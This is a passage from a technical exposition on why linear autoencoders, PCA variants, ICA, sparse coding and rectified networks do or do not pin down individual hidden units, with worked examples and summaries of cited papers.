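which is already a singular value decomposition. Its left singular vectors are the principal directions, and its singular values, about 0.94 and 0.87 in the example, put them in order of variance. If the penalty made the decoder's columns orthonormal without shrinking them, both singular values would be 1 and any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane would be an equally valid answer. A very weak penalty comes close to this. At λ = 0.01 the singular values are 0.9994 and 0.9987, so one would have to train the network very accurately to tell the two directions apart.

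The unknown rotation Q mixes the columns of V, so the data determine the decoder's singular vectors but not what any single unit computes.

Kunin and colleagues tested the formula on a 20 by 20 data matrix with singular values 1 to 20, using ten units and λ = 10. Their loss sums the squared errors instead of averaging them, so their λ = 10 corresponds to λ = 0.5 here. The formula predicts that the network keeps 97.5% of the strongest direction and 91.7% of the tenth. After 4,000 passes through the data, the encoder and decoder had become transposes of each other only in the network with weight decay on both matrices. The measured shrinkage matched the formula's predictions for many values of λ. When they repeated the comparison on 10,000 MNIST digits with nine units, only the network with weight decay on both matrices had a decoder whose left singular vectors matched the principal directions.

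### The link to probabilistic PCA

Michael Tipping and Christopher Bishop gave PCA a statistical form in 1999. Probabilistic PCA assumes that k independent hidden causes, each normally distributed with variance 1, produce the input through a matrix F, and that every input also has independent noise with variance τ. The best-fitting matrix is

F = U diag(√(s1 − τ), ..., √(sₖ − τ)) Qᵀ.

This is nearly the decoder above. If τ = λ, the only difference is a factor of √sᵢ along each principal direction, and Kunin and colleagues prove that this rescaling of the data's directions makes the two models' stationary points coincide. One model drops directions whose variance is below the noise level, and the other drops those whose variance is below λ.

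With τ = 1 in the running example, the columns of F can be √8 u1 and √3 u2. The hidden causes then contribute variances of 8 and 3, and the noise adds 1 to every input, so the total covariance is diag(9, 4, 1). But the covariance depends on F only through FFᵀ, which is the same for every Q. So even a model with explicit hidden causes cannot identify them if it treats them as normally distributed.

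### Unequal penalties

Giving each unit its own penalty removes the rotations. Bao and colleagues replace the single λ with λ₁ < λ₂ < ... < λₖ, where λᵢ multiplies the squared encoder and decoder weights of unit i. They prove that V = Wᵀ still holds at every stationary point, and that at full-rank stationary points each unit lies along a single principal direction, with only the order and signs of the units free to vary. At the minimum, the order is also fixed, and unit i equals ±√(1 − λᵢ/sᵢ) uᵢ.

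The order follows from how much each unit adds to the objective. A unit with penalty λ on a direction with variance s adds 2λ − λ²/s. Suppose the penalties in the running example are 1 and 2.

| Arrangement | Unit 1 (penalty 1) | Unit 2 (penalty 2) | Discarded variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 on u1, unit 2 on u2 | 1.889 | 3.000 | 1 | 5.889 |
| Unit 1 on u2, unit 2 on u1 | 1.750 | 3.556 | 1 | 6.306 |

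A heavier penalty makes a unit shorter, so it reproduces less of its direction. That does least harm where there is least variance.

Intermediate angles are not stationary either. Turning both units of the best network by θ while keeping the product VW fixed leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, but the objective becomes 5.889 + 0.778 sin²θ, which has zero slope only at 0 and 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, adjusting the units' lengths lowers the objective from 6.667 to the 6.306 in the table, and the resulting network is a saddle. Bao and colleagues prove that every local minimum is global.

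A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, doubted the proof that V = Wᵀ and gave a counterexample to one of its inequalities. The result can still be proved by treating each unit separately. Let a be the difference between unit i's encoder row and its decoder column. At a stationary point, R = (I − VW)C has no negative eigenvalues, and the zero gradient implies aᵀRa + λᵢ‖a‖² = 0. Neither term can be negative, so a must be zero.

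The theorem requires every penalty to be smaller than sₖ. If unit 2's penalty were 5 in the example, its optimal weights would be zero, because reproducing the second input would add more to the loss through the penalty than it would remove in reconstruction error. Choosing the penalties therefore requires some idea of the eigenvalues beforehand.

### Dropping the last units

In 2014, Oren Rippel, Michael Gelbart and Ryan Adams proposed a different way to order the units, called nested dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off random units during training. Nested dropout draws a random number b for each example and switches off every unit after unit b, so unit 1 is always active and the last unit is active least often. According to Bao and colleagues, Rippel and his co-authors proved that the best linear autoencoder under this procedure has the ordered principal components as its units.

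The random draws keep the weights fluctuating, so Bao and colleagues replaced the random loss with its average. If the two values of b are equally likely in the running example, the objective is half the error with unit 1 alone plus half the error with both units. This is (5 + 1)/2 = 3 for the principal components, (7.5 + 1)/2 = 4.25 for the units turned by 45 degrees, and (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 for the principal components in the wrong order.

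Only the ordered principal components minimize the nested dropout loss, provided the eigenvalues are distinct and every b has positive probability. For each b, the error of the first b units is lowest when their part of VW is the projection onto the first b principal directions. The principal components achieve all of these minima at once, so any other optimal network must do so too. Unit b's own contribution is then the projection for b minus the projection for b − 1, which is the projection onto ub.

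However, each unit's scale is still undetermined. Multiplying unit 1's encoder weights by 10 and dividing its decoder weights by 10 doesn't change any of the errors. Unequal weight decay fixes each unit's scale as well as its direction, but it also shrinks the reconstruction.

Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders*, independently arrived at nearly the same objective. They add up the errors of the first unit, the first two units and so on. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is the averaged nested dropout loss with equal probabilities. In the example, the sum is 6 for the principal components and 8.5 for the units turned by 45 degrees. Every stationary point of this loss is also a stationary point of the ordinary one, but the reverse is not true. If all k units contribute, each decoder column at a stationary point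 must be a multiple of a single eigenvector. Networks with rotated units, which are optimal under the ordinary loss, are therefore not stationary points of this one, and networks with the right components in the wrong order are saddle points.

Oftadeh and colleagues compute the sum of k errors without making k separate reconstructions. They count how often each pair of units appears together. Units i and j are both active in k + 1 − max(i, j) of the errors, so the loss can be computed from the dot products between decoder columns, multiplied by these fixed counts. The number of matrix operations then does not grow with k. Nested sparse autoencoders also train early units to work without the later ones.

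### Why variational autoencoders align their units

A variational autoencoder adds random noise to its code. For each input, the encoder gives every unit a mean and a noise variance, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a random draw. A penalty keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so the network cannot reduce the noise to zero. In the linear version, the means are Wx, and each unit i has independent noise with variance dᵢ, which is the same for every input.

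James Lucas and colleagues showed in 2019 that this linear network can learn the individual principal components, as Bao and colleagues report. The alignment comes from the noise. If vᵢ is the decoder column of unit i, its noise adds dᵢ‖vᵢ‖² to the reconstruction error. Let τ again be the noise variance that the model assumes in the inputs. The best choice of dᵢ is then τ/(τ + ‖vᵢ‖²), and after this choice the noise adds a total of

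τ log(1 + ‖v1‖²/τ) + ... + τ log(1 + ‖vₖ‖²/τ)

to the objective, measured in units of squared error. The other terms don't change when the units rotate, so this sum determines the angle.

With τ = 1 in the running example, the optimal decoder columns are those of probabilistic PCA, with squared lengths 8 and 3. The sum is log 9 + log 4, or about 3.58. Rotating the units by 45 degrees gives both columns a squared length of 5.5 and raises the sum to 2 log 6.5, or about 3.74. Swapping the units leaves the sum at 3.58. A variational autoencoder therefore aligns its units with the principal components but does not order them.

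Bao and colleagues point out that this amounts to unequal weight decay on the decoder, except that the penalties depend on the weights. In the example, the penalties are 1/(1 + 8) = 1/9 for the unit on u1 and 1/4 for the unit on u2, so the direction with more variance again has the smaller penalty.

If the noise in different units could be correlated, it could rotate along with the units, and the loss would be the same at every angle. The alignment thus depends on the restriction to independent noise. Michal Rolínek, Dominik Zietlow and Georg Martius called the alignment accidental in the title of their 2019 paper, *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. The linear objective also depends on the data only through C, so, like Sanger's rule, it cannot recover the independent causes p and q of the earlier example.

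### A steep fall and a nearly flat valley

All these objectives have the right minimum, but they differ in how strongly they pull the units towards it. The next table shows how much each objective rises when the two units turn away from the principal components without changing length.

| Units turned by | Equal penalties | Penalties 1 and 2 | Averaged nested dropout | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
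| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0 | 0.39 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.78 | 2.50 | 0 |

These differences are small compared with the increase in the objective from learning the wrong subspace, so training has two stages. The network first moves quickly into the principal subspace, where the reconstruction error is low, and then moves slowly along a narrow, curved valley towards the right rotation. With penalties 1 and 2, units that are still 5 degrees from that rotation raise the objective by only 0.1%, so someone watching the training curve would probably conclude that learning had finished.

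The condition number measures this problem as the ratio of the objective's largest curvature at the minimum to its smallest. Gradient descent needs steps small enough for the steepest direction, so the number of steps needed along the flattest direction grows roughly in proportion to this ratio. With penalties 1 and 2 in the running example, the steepest direction stretches unit 1, the flattest is mostly a rotation, and the condition number is about 100. If the step size is just right for the steepest direction, reducing the error in the flattest one by a factor of 100 takes about 460 steps.

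More units make matters much worse. For unequal penalties, Bao and colleagues prove that the condition number is at least

2(k − 1)(s1 − sₖ)[(s2 − sₖ) + ... + (sₖ₋₁ − sₖ)]/(s1sₖ).

For two units the sum in square brackets is empty and the bound says nothing. For ten units and eigenvalues 10, 9, ..., 1 it is about 583, and for a hundred units and eigenvalues 100, 99, ..., 1 it is about 951,000. For averaged nested dropout, the corresponding bound is

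8s1(k − 1)²/(s1 − sₖ).

If sₖ is far below s₁, this is about 648 for ten units and 78,408 for a hundred. It compares stretching with rotation and excludes each unit's free scale, along which the loss is completely flat.

Both bounds assume the best possible penalties or probabilities, and choosing these requires already knowing the eigenvalues. Even that knowledge is of limited use. Bao and colleagues calculated the penalties that minimize the condition number for MNIST, and found that they slowed early training considerably.

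### How slow it is in practice

Bao and colleagues trained linear autoencoders with 20 units on the 60,000 MNIST training images. They compared equal and unequal penalties, both forms of nested dropout, a linear variational autoencoder and a method of their own. As the theory predicts, the network with equal penalties did not align its units with the principal components. Those with unequal penalties or nested dropout were slow to align when trained by gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next. Unequal penalties were the slowest, though training with Adam sped them up.

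They tested networks with 2 to 500 units on 5,000 generated data points with 1,000 dimensions, and measured how long each took to bring its alignment distance down to 0.3. This distance is 0 when every principal direction has a decoder column parallel to it, and it grows as the squared cosines of the angles between them fall. The target is lenient, since two units each 33 degrees off would meet it. Networks trained with momentum still took far longer as the number of units grew, under both unequal penalties and averaged nested dropout. Adam sped up both methods, but neither reached the target within 50,000 passes through the data when the number of units was large.

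The probabilities used in the experiment may cause part of the trouble with nested dropout. The chance of stopping after unit b was 0.1 × 0.9ᵇ for every unit but the last, as Rippel and his co-authors recommend. Only about 3 draws in a million then stop after unit 100, and only those draws distinguish unit 100 from unit 101. Equal probabilities would help the later units, but the bound above shows that they could not remove the problem.

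These results weaken what one can infer about single units from the theorems. Even if the data and the objective determine every unit at the minimum, a network trained for an ordinary length of time can still have units whose angles come largely from its initial weights. A researcher cannot tell from a good reconstruction error whether the units' angles still depend largely on those weights.

### Turning the units directly

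The valley is a property of these objectives, and a different update can avoid it. Bao and colleagues propose the rotation-augmented gradient, which adds a small rotation of the units to each step of gradient descent on the plain reconstruction error. The rotation uses a matrix A computed from K, the covariance matrix of the code. Each entry of A is half the corresponding entry of K above the diagonal, minus half of it below the diagonal, and zero on the diagonal. Each step adds αAW to the encoder W and subtracts αVA from the decoder V, where α is the learning rate.

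For the units turned by 45 degrees, K has −2.5 off the diagonal. With α = 0.01, the extra terms turn both units about 0.7 degrees towards u1 and u2, whereas the first step of Sanger's rule turned only unit 1. The new method turns the encoder and decoder together, so the product VW stays the same except for a tiny term in α². The network can therefore learn its subspace and its rotation separately, without either slowing the other down.

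Once the network has found the subspace, the rotation stops only when the units' outputs are uncorrelated. Bao and colleagues prove that an orthonormal set of units then converges to the principal components, and that the correctly ordered arrangement is stable. Near that arrangement, the remaining covariances shrink exponentially, at a rate set by the smallest gap between the eigenvalues. Learning is therefore still slow when variances are nearly equal, but a large number of units alone does not slow it. In the experiments, the method aligned the units faster than the penalties and nested dropout did under gradient descent with momentum, and it worked much better with large codes.

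Like Sanger's rule, the rotation-augmented gradient is not the gradient of any loss, and it doesn't combine directly with Adam. If only the principal directions are needed, it is simpler to train with equal weight decay and then apply singular value decomposition to the decoder once.

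## Sparse coding and independent component analysis of natural images

The objectives for linear networks so far depend on the data only through the covariance C, so none of them can recover the independent causes p and q of the earlier example, where x1 = 3(p + q)/√2 and x2 = 2(p − q)/√2. Two datasets can have the same covariance but distributions with different shapes. A penalty that favours sparse codes, in which most units are close to zero at any moment, also depends on the shape. With such a penalty, networks trained on photographs learn units that detect short edges, while the principal components of the same photographs are patterns that cover the whole image.

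### What whitening leaves open

Whitening transforms the data so that all inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In the running example, it divides the first input by 3 and the second by 2, and leaves the third unchanged. The first two whitened inputs, z1 and z2, have the identity matrix I as their covariance matrix. A rotation Q turns this into QIQᵀ, which is still I. Every direction now has variance 1, so PCA can't rank directions by variance.

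Whitening still helps in finding p and q. In the original data, p moves the inputs along (3, 2) and q moves them along (3, −2). These directions are 67 degrees apart, so no two units with perpendicular weight vectors can compute p and q. After whitening, z1 = (p + q)/√2 and z2 = (p − q)/√2, so the two directions are perpendicular and a rotation recovers both causes. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, prove more generally that if the data are an invertible linear mixture of k independent sources, the whitened data differ from the sources only by an orthogonal matrix and the scale of each source. This reduces the number of unknowns from k² to k(k − 1)/2, the same number that the subspace rule leaves undetermined.

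If the sources are Gaussian (normally distributed), nothing can remove this freedom. The density of whitened Gaussian data depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of data points is round. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, note that statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, a relative of probabilistic PCA, and named it factor rotation. Independent non-Gaussian sources do not give a round cloud. For example, two independent uniform sources fill a square whose sides are parallel to the source axes.

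### How a sparsity penalty selects an angle

Suppose p and q follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails than a Gaussian. The penalty is the mean absolute activity of each unit. The table gives its value for two sources, each with variance 1.

| Distribution of the sources | Units on the source axes | Units turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.707 | 0.750 |
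| Gaussian | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Uniform | 0.866 | 0.816 |

For Laplace sources and an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the penalty is

(1 + sin θ cos θ) / (√2(sin θ + cos θ)).

The penalty rises steadily up to 45 degrees and falls back to 0.707 at 90 degrees, where the units have swapped sources. Minimizing the penalty therefore identifies p and q up to order and sign, and the reconstruction error does not favor any other solution.

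Single data points show where the difference comes from. When p = 2 and q = 0, the total activity is 2 on the source axes but 2.83 if the units are turned by 45 degrees, because both units then respond. When p = q = 1, the total is 2 on the source axes and 1.41 at 45 degrees. Laplace sources produce many points like the first, since one source is often near zero while the other is large, and uniform sources produce many like the second. For uniform sources, the same penalty is therefore lowest at 45 degrees, where each unit mixes the two sources equally.

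A sparsity penalty therefore assumes that the sources are sparse, and it gives the wrong units if they are not. A more general criterion is distance from a Gaussian. Roughly speaking, the central limit theorem implies that a sum of independent variables is more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so Hyvärinen and colleagues describe ICA (independent component analysis) as a search for the least Gaussian outputs. One measure is kurtosis, which for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average fourth power minus 3. It equals 3 for a Laplace source, 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform one. At 45 degrees to the source axes, each value halves, so the Gaussian's stays at 0. Maximizing the absolute kurtosis therefore finds the right axes for both Laplace and uniform sources, but it still cannot identify them for Gaussian sources.

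Either criterion works only if the scale of the units is fixed. Otherwise a linear autoencoder can bring the penalty close to zero by shrinking its encoder weights and enlarging its decoder weights, without making the code sparser in a useful sense.

### When independence determines the sources

In ICA, the outputs should be statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. This is stricter than zero covariance. With uniform p and q, z1 reaches its maximum of 2.45 only when p and q are both at their maximum of 1.73, and z2 must then be zero, so the whitened inputs are not independent even though they are uncorrelated. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presented ICA as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only up to second order, meaning that it can only make the covariances zero.

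Comon also proved conditions under which this stricter demand is enough to identify the sources. Suppose the data are x = As, where A is an unknown invertible matrix and the k entries of s are independent sources, none of them constant and at most one of them Gaussian. If k linear units form an invertible map and their outputs are pairwise independent, then each unit computes exactly one source, multiplied by a nonzero constant. Only the order, signs and scales of the sources remain undetermined.

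The proof uses a theorem that Georges Darmois and V. Skitovich published independently in 1953. According to the theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian or constant.

Pavan and Miranda outline the reason. The characteristic function of a variable u is the average of e^(iωu), and it describes the whole distribution of u. When independent variables are added, their characteristic functions multiply, so the logarithms add. If the two sums are independent, the logarithm of their joint characteristic function is a function of ω1 plus a function of ω2. But each shared variable contributes a function of aω1 + bω2, where a and b are its weights in the two sums. The shared variables can cancel each other's mixed terms only if all these functions are polynomials, and only Gaussian and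 constant variables have characteristic functions whose logarithm is a polynomial. For p + q and p − q with Gaussian p and q, the functions are proportional to (ω1 + ω2)² and (ω1 − ω2)², and their mixed terms cancel.

Ignoring scale, the outputs are Qs for some orthogonal matrix Q. Unless Q only reorders the sources and flips their signs, at least two of its columns have two or more nonzero entries. Two sources would then each contribute to more than one output, and both would have to be Gaussian, which the theorem rules out. A single Gaussian source is allowed because only one direction remains for it once the directions of the other sources are fixed.

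*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a more direct proof. The log density of independent variables is a sum of functions of one variable each, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero. This condition is enough to determine the mixing matrix without the Darmois-Skitovich theorem.

### Nonlinear PCA

A small change to Oja's subspace rule makes it sensitive to more than covariance. In his nonlinear PCA rule, each output passes through a function g before it enters the update. For whitened inputs z and outputs y = Wz, the rule is

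change in W = ηg(y)(z − Wᵀg(y))ᵀ.

If g(y) = y, this is the subspace rule again. A nonlinear g breaks the rotational symmetry, as a rectifier does.

A short calculation shows what replaces it. Take two independent sources with the same symmetric distribution, and an odd function g (one with g(−y) = −g(y)). Suppose the two units are on the source axes, with weights of the length at which the rule leaves them unchanged on average. If something then turns both units slightly, the angle grows or shrinks at the rate

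(average slope of g) − (average of g(y)²).

For the subspace rule this rate is 1 − 1 = 0, so learning neither corrects nor amplifies rotations, and noise makes the units drift. The rate is also zero for Gaussian sources, whatever g is. If g is a soft threshold that sets outputs between −1 and 1 to zero and moves the others 1 closer to zero, the rate is about −0.18 for Laplace sources and +0.17 for uniform ones. Learning then corrects a small rotation away from Laplace sources but amplifies one away from uniform sources. A function that flattens out, such as the hyperbolic tangent, has the opposite effect. The choice of g has the same role as the choice of penalty, and it requires knowing roughly what kind of source to expect.

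### The sparse linear autoencoder

The same symmetry breaking is possible with an explicit objective. Le, Karpenko and colleagues (2011), in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, took a linear autoencoder with tied weights and added a sparsity penalty:

average of ‖x − WᵀWx‖² + λ × (average total absolute activity).

They used a smooth approximation to the absolute value and put the weight on the reconstruction error instead of the penalty. The only effect of moving the weight is that a large weight in their version corresponds to a small λ here.

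For whitened data, the reconstruction error is ‖I − WᵀW‖², the sum of the squared entries of I − WᵀW, so it depends only on W. With no more units than inputs, this equals ‖I − WWᵀ‖² plus a constant, which is lowest when the rows of W are orthonormal. As λ shrinks towards zero, the objective therefore approaches standard ICA, which minimizes the same sparsity penalty with the rows of W held exactly orthonormal.

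At λ = 0 every rotation is equally good, but for any positive λ the penalty breaks the tie. For two Laplace sources, being 45 degrees from the correct rotation raises the objective by about 0.086λ. A larger λ pulls more strongly towards the correct rotation but also shortens the weights, to a length of 0.991 at λ = 0.1, while a small λ leaves the objective nearly flat along the rotation. Unequal weight decay has the same trade-off.

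When the network compresses whitened data, the sparsity penalty selects the subspace as well as the axes within it, because every direction has variance 1 and every k-dimensional subspace therefore gives the same reconstruction error. In the running example with all three inputs whitened, any plane gives an error of 1. To keep the principal subspace, people have to project the data onto it before whitening.

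Le and colleagues were mainly interested in overcomplete networks, which have more units than inputs. Standard ICA cannot train these because it requires orthonormal weight vectors, which cannot outnumber the input dimensions. The autoencoder's objective still applies, but it is no longer equivalent to ICA, and the length of the weights must be limited to stop some units from becoming inactive. On 20,000 image patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the autoencoder took an hour to train with six times as many units as pixels, compared with two days for an earlier overcomplete method. It also tolerated poor whitening better than ICA, keeping the structure of its filters on raw or approximately whitened patches, where ICA's filters were very noisy.

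### What PCA finds in photographs

Photographs are a good test because their statistics are far from Gaussian. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) first used Sanger's rule to compute all 64 principal components of 8 by 8 pixel patches from natural scenes. The components cover the whole patch and range from coarse to fine. The first few look oriented, as some of Sanger's own units did, but this orientation does not come from edges in the images. Olshausen and Field got components that looked identical when they randomized the phases of the images.

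An image can be described as a sum of waves, and the phase of each wave is its position. An edge is a place where waves of many different frequencies line up. Randomizing the phases destroys every edge and leaves something that looks like noise, but it keeps the strength of each wave and therefore the covariance C between pixels. Any method that uses only C has to give the same answer for a picture of a forest and for the noise made from it. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, conclude that many important structures in images require statistics beyond those of pairs of pixels.

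### Olshausen and Field's sparse code

For their sparse code, Olshausen and Field minimized

average squared error + λ × (sum over units of log(1 + (activity/σ)²)),

where σ sets the scale of the activity. Two other penalties, including the absolute value, gave similar results. The decoder is linear, so each unit contributes a fixed pattern to the reconstruction, but there is no linear encoder. For each patch, the network adjusts the activities until the objective is as low as possible, and the patterns then change slowly by gradient descent. To stop the patterns from growing while the activities shrink, they kept the variance of every unit's activity equal.

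Olshausen and Field trained 192 units on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest, after filtering the images to whiten them roughly. The patterns the units learned settled after about 400,000 patches. Nearly all of them were localized (confined to a small part of the patch), oriented, and tuned to a limited range of spatial frequencies. Those are the three main spatial properties of simple cells in the visual cortex, and earlier learning algorithms had not produced a complete set of patterns with all three. The match in detail was only fair, since the patterns' average length was 1.3 times their width, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

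The units became much sparser. Their kurtosis was 20 after training and 7 with random patterns, under the same penalty.

Olshausen and Field used artificial images to test whether the penalty itself favours edges. The network learned single pixels when they built the images from a few active pixels, and gratings (striped patterns across the whole image) when they built them from a few gratings. It also recovered small overlapping wave patterns that were not at right angles to one another. So the localized edges come from the photographs, given the assumption that few causes are active at once.

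Their later paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), explores codes with more units than the data have effective dimensions. Sparse autoencoders for language models now operate in this setting.

### Three ways to whiten a photograph

Bell and Sejnowski came to similar filters from the side of independence. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, took 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four scenes of trees and leaves and trained 144 units, one per pixel. They passed each output through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1 and maximized the joint entropy of the results, which is highest when they fill the available space evenly. If the S-shape matches the distribution of the sources, this makes the outputs independent. The learning rule is

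change in W = η(I − tanh(y/2)yᵀ)W.

With y in place of tanh(y/2), the rule would stop changing the weights once the outputs were white, whatever their rotation. The tanh makes the updates depend on higher-order statistics as well.

Their most useful comparison, for the question of what fixes the units, is between three sets of filters that all whiten the data perfectly.

| Filters | What they look like | Mean kurtosis of the outputs |
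|---|---|---|
| Principal components, rescaled | Waves across the whole patch | 3.74 |
| Symmetric whitening | One pixel minus its surroundings | 4.5 |
| ICA | Mostly localized, oriented edge detectors | 10.04 |

Symmetric whitening uses W = C^(−1/2), the whitening matrix that equals its own transpose. The three sets of units differ only by rotations, but a researcher who looked at a single unit would describe the network as a frequency analyser, a pixel sharpener or an edge detector, depending on which set the unit came from.

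The ICA solution did not seem to depend on the starting point. Bell and Sejnowski got qualitatively similar results when they repeated the training from several random sets of weights, and when they used unwhitened data. This does not show that the same 144 filters return each time, since two runs could produce different edge detectors.

Other choices did affect the results. Bell and Sejnowski's filters were mostly very fine, whereas Olshausen and Field's covered a broad range of scales. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen's preprocessed images, the patterns came out much like his, so at least part of the disagreement was due to how the two groups filtered the photographs. Their algorithm also assumes that all sources have positive kurtosis. They acknowledge that a method without this assumption finds a few low-kurtosis sources in the same data that theirs misses.

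Photographs also do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions exactly. Bell and Sejnowski warn that a data set may have no ICA solution at all. The outputs of their ICA filters were closer to independent than those of the other two filter sets, but this only makes the ICA filters the best available linear description. Objects in real scenes hide one another, so their contributions to the image do not add in the way that As requires.

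### When the mixture is nonlinear

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that Comon's theorem fails if A can be any invertible nonlinear function. For example, we can take independent Laplace sources p and q, each with variance 1, stretch each one separately so that it becomes Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and then undo the stretching. The rotation keeps the two Gaussian variables independent, so the results are again independent Laplace variables of variance 1. But they are not p and q, since the point (1, 0), where only p is active, moves to about (0.63, 0.63).

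No measure of independence or sparsity can distinguish the new pair from the old one, because their joint distributions are identical. The Gaussian rotation problem therefore returns, however far from Gaussian the sources are. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that popular deep generative models, such as variational autoencoders, also have this problem because they usually start from white Gaussian codes.

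Francesco Locatello and colleagues made the same point in 2019 about disentanglement, the attempt to give each unit of a deep network its own factor of variation, such as an object's colour or position. They proved that disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about the data or the model. They also trained more than 12,000 models to compare methods, and found that the random seed and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

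### Extra information, or a simpler mixture

One way to identify the sources is to observe something besides the data points, and this works even for linear mixtures. Suppose the sources p and q are independent Gaussians, with variances 1.5 and 0.5 in the morning and 0.5 and 1.5 in the afternoon. Over the whole day, their covariance matrix is the identity. Units rotated 45 degrees from the source axes have a covariance of 0.5 in the morning and −0.5 in the afternoon, and only units along the source axes have zero covariance at both times. Knowing the time of day is therefore enough to recover sources that could not be recovered otherwise.

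Order in time can also identify the source axes without labels. Suppose p has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value and q has one of 0.1. If the two units are rotated 45 degrees from the source axes, each has a covariance of 0.4 with the other's previous value, compared with zero when they lie on the source axes.

Hyvärinen and colleagues review theorems that extend both ideas to general nonlinear mixtures. The theorems require either a suitable time structure or an observed auxiliary variable that changes the sources' distributions enough. The stretch-and-rotate construction has to match a particular distribution, so when the sources' distributions change, it generally produces variables that are no longer independent. A collection of unlabelled photographs has neither an order in time nor labels that could serve as the auxiliary variable.

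The alternative is to allow fewer kinds of mixture. Erikson and Koivunen, in *Blind Identifiability of Class of Nonlinear Instantaneous ICA Models*, consider functions that satisfy an addition theorem, meaning that f(u + v) can be computed from f(u) and f(v) alone. The exponential is one example, since it turns sums into products. If the inputs are products of powers of positive sources, taking logarithms gives a linear mixture, to which Comon's theorem applies.

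A mixture can also be sparse in the sense that each source affects only some of the inputs. For example, if two sources p and q produce the three inputs p, q and p + q, they act through four connections. Replacing p and q with a rotated pair requires at least five, unless the rotation only swaps them or changes their signs. The description with the fewest connections is therefore the right one, even for Gaussian sources. This kind of sparsity doesn't imply sparse activity, or vice versa.

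*Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023) mentions sparsity and data from several distributions as typical assumptions for identifying single components. Its own goal is weaker: to recover each hidden variable, which is a vector, only up to an invertible map. This leaves the same ambiguity within each vector as the matrix G does in a linear autoencoder, except that the map can also be nonlinear.

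## Rectified units: a toy model and grid cells

A sparsity penalty singles out the hidden units' axes by adding a term to the objective, while a rectifier, or ReLU (rectified linear unit), can do so through the architecture because it acts on each unit separately. This works only if the rectifier is applied to the hidden units and their inputs reach zero, where the function bends. Requiring weights or activities to be non-negative is a related way to break the symmetry, and neuroscientists have used it to explain the hexagonal firing patterns of grid cells.

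### Which maps pass through a rectifier

In a linear network, the next layer can undo any invertible map of the code. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out what survives when a function σ acts on each unit. They looked for invertible matrices A that have a partner B with

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

If B exists, the next layer can recover the original output by multiplying by B⁻¹. For a ReLU, A can only reorder the units and multiply each one by a positive number, and B then equals A.

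A rotation fails this test. Turning the vector (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees gives (1.414, 0), which the rectifier leaves unchanged. Rectifying first gives (1, 0), which the same rotation turns into (0.707, 0.707). Some other matrix B could make the two results match for this vector, but no B works for (0, −1). Rectifying that vector gives (0, 0), which every matrix maps to itself, while rotating it first gives (0.707, −0.707), which the rectifier turns into (0.707, 0).

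The general proof needs only three kinds of input. Let eⱼ be the vector with a 1 for unit j and zeros elsewhere.

- For −eⱼ, the right-hand side is zero, so column j of A cannot contain a negative number.
- For eⱼ, the equation then says that column j of A equals column j of B, so A = B.
- For eᵢ − eⱼ, let a and b be the entries of columns i and j in some row of A. The equation requires max(0, a − b) = a, so if a is positive, b must be zero.

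Each row of A therefore has at most one nonzero entry. Since A is invertible, every row and every column has exactly one, and all of these entries are positive.

Other functions leave different amounts of freedom.

| Function applied to each unit | Maps that the next layer can undo |
|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | Any invertible map |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| Logistic sigmoid | Reordering only |
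| A power such as x³ | Reordering and any nonzero rescaling |

Some of the results in this table are older. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) credits Wood and Shawe-Taylor with a very general account of which nonlinearities commute with which finite groups of linear maps.

Rectifying the k units reduces the continuous freedom from k² dimensions to k, one scale per unit. Flipping a unit's sign, which is harmless in a linear network, now changes the output.

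Godfrey and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They transformed the input to one rectified layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy recovered much better after a random reordering with positive rescaling than after a random rotation. In a larger classifier, they counted how many units responded to a recognizable visual concept. Rotating the axes reduced this number if the layer ended in a ReLU, but not in two networks whose corresponding layer had no activation function. This is fairly direct evidence that the rectifier makes single units easier to interpret than arbitrary directions.

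Even so, different training runs may not find the same units. Godfrey and colleagues also joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, trained from a different random seed. When the connecting map could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers. An unrestricted linear map did better, so the two networks' units were not just the same units in a different order.

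### A rectifier on the output

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the rectifier acts on the output and the hidden layer is linear:

code = Wx, output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each entry of x stands for one feature of the input, such as the presence of a curve in an image. The entry is zero with probability S and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The vector b contains biases, which are constants added to the outputs. The loss is the squared error weighted by each feature's importance.

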